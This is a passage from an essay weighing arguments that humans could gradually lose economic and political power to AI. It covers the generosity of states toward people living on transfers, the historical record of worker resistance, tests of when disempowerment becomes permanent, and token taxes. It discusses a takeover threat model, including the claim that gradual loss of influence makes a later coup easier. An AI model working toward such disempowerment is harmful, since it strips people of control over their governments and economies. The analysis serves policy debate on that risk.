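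Transfers may be more secure than this suggests. Rich countries already support many people whose work employers don't want, especially the elderly, and Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop them from supporting everyone. But pensioners vote, their countries still depend on other people's work, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Nobody has seen how generous a state would be if almost all its citizens depended on its support because employers didn't want their work.

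Duvenaud expects people living on a basic income to turn to politics full-time, because persuading the government to pay their group more would be the only way to get ahead. Governments would then have a reason to shut them out of politics. He also worries that people would have to compete for resources with AI beings that seemed more deserving, and that supporting "legacy" humans might come to look wasteful.

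### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that this account portrays people as too passive. He thinks it includes only feedback that worsens the loss of power and leaves out feedback that might stop it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere, because Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions.

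He is right that people will resist, and the fear of losing power could cause serious conflict long before AI has taken most jobs. But the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as he concedes, and the writers' strike put pressure on studios only because the studios needed writers. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while employers still need workers. Kulveit and his co-authors would add that countries that protected human workers might fall behind those that didn't. That pressure is real, but countries with very different taxes and labour laws have traded for decades without all becoming alike.

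If people lose power gradually, they could keep the right to vote and regulate AI while those rights lose their force. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for making AI agents answerable in court, relies on politics as the remedy because people will still have those rights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a better test, which counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that test, a government that lets AI run its tax office hasn't permanently disempowered anyone if officials can still take the work back, but it might have if nobody is left who knows how to do it.

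Aligned AI might help people notice the danger in time. Anyone could ask their own AI which laws would leave them powerless in twenty years and vote accordingly. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he sees two problems. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate to prevent it, as happens with wars. A government might also deny citizens AI that was good at organising protests against it, leaving them with what he calls "hobbled" versions. Whether people got good advice would then depend on who controlled the AI they were allowed to use.

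Nobody knows how long this would take. Even if AI could do every job better, employers might still hire people for a while because AI was being used for more valuable work. Duvenaud thinks the trouble of employing people would eventually outweigh the benefit, much as few firms would want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. He expects people to lose influence gradually first, which would make a coup easier later.

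The process is at most just beginning, and workers still have most of the leverage they would lose if the argument is right. Irwin and his co-authors cite research suggesting that AI has hurt young workers in exposed jobs but not experienced workers. *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, describes a model in which workers start with 57 per cent of national income, close to the long-run American figure. Their share would have to fall to 52 per cent in a single year before tax revenue dropped.

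Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax tokens before that changes. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process and that companies charge for. A 10 per cent tax would add 10 cents to each dollar of AI use. Each country would tax the AI use within its borders, so countries without AI companies would get revenue too. ITIF objects that the tax would make it more expensive for firms to become productive. The tax could also undermine its own purpose, because a government with a large income from tokens would need its workers less.
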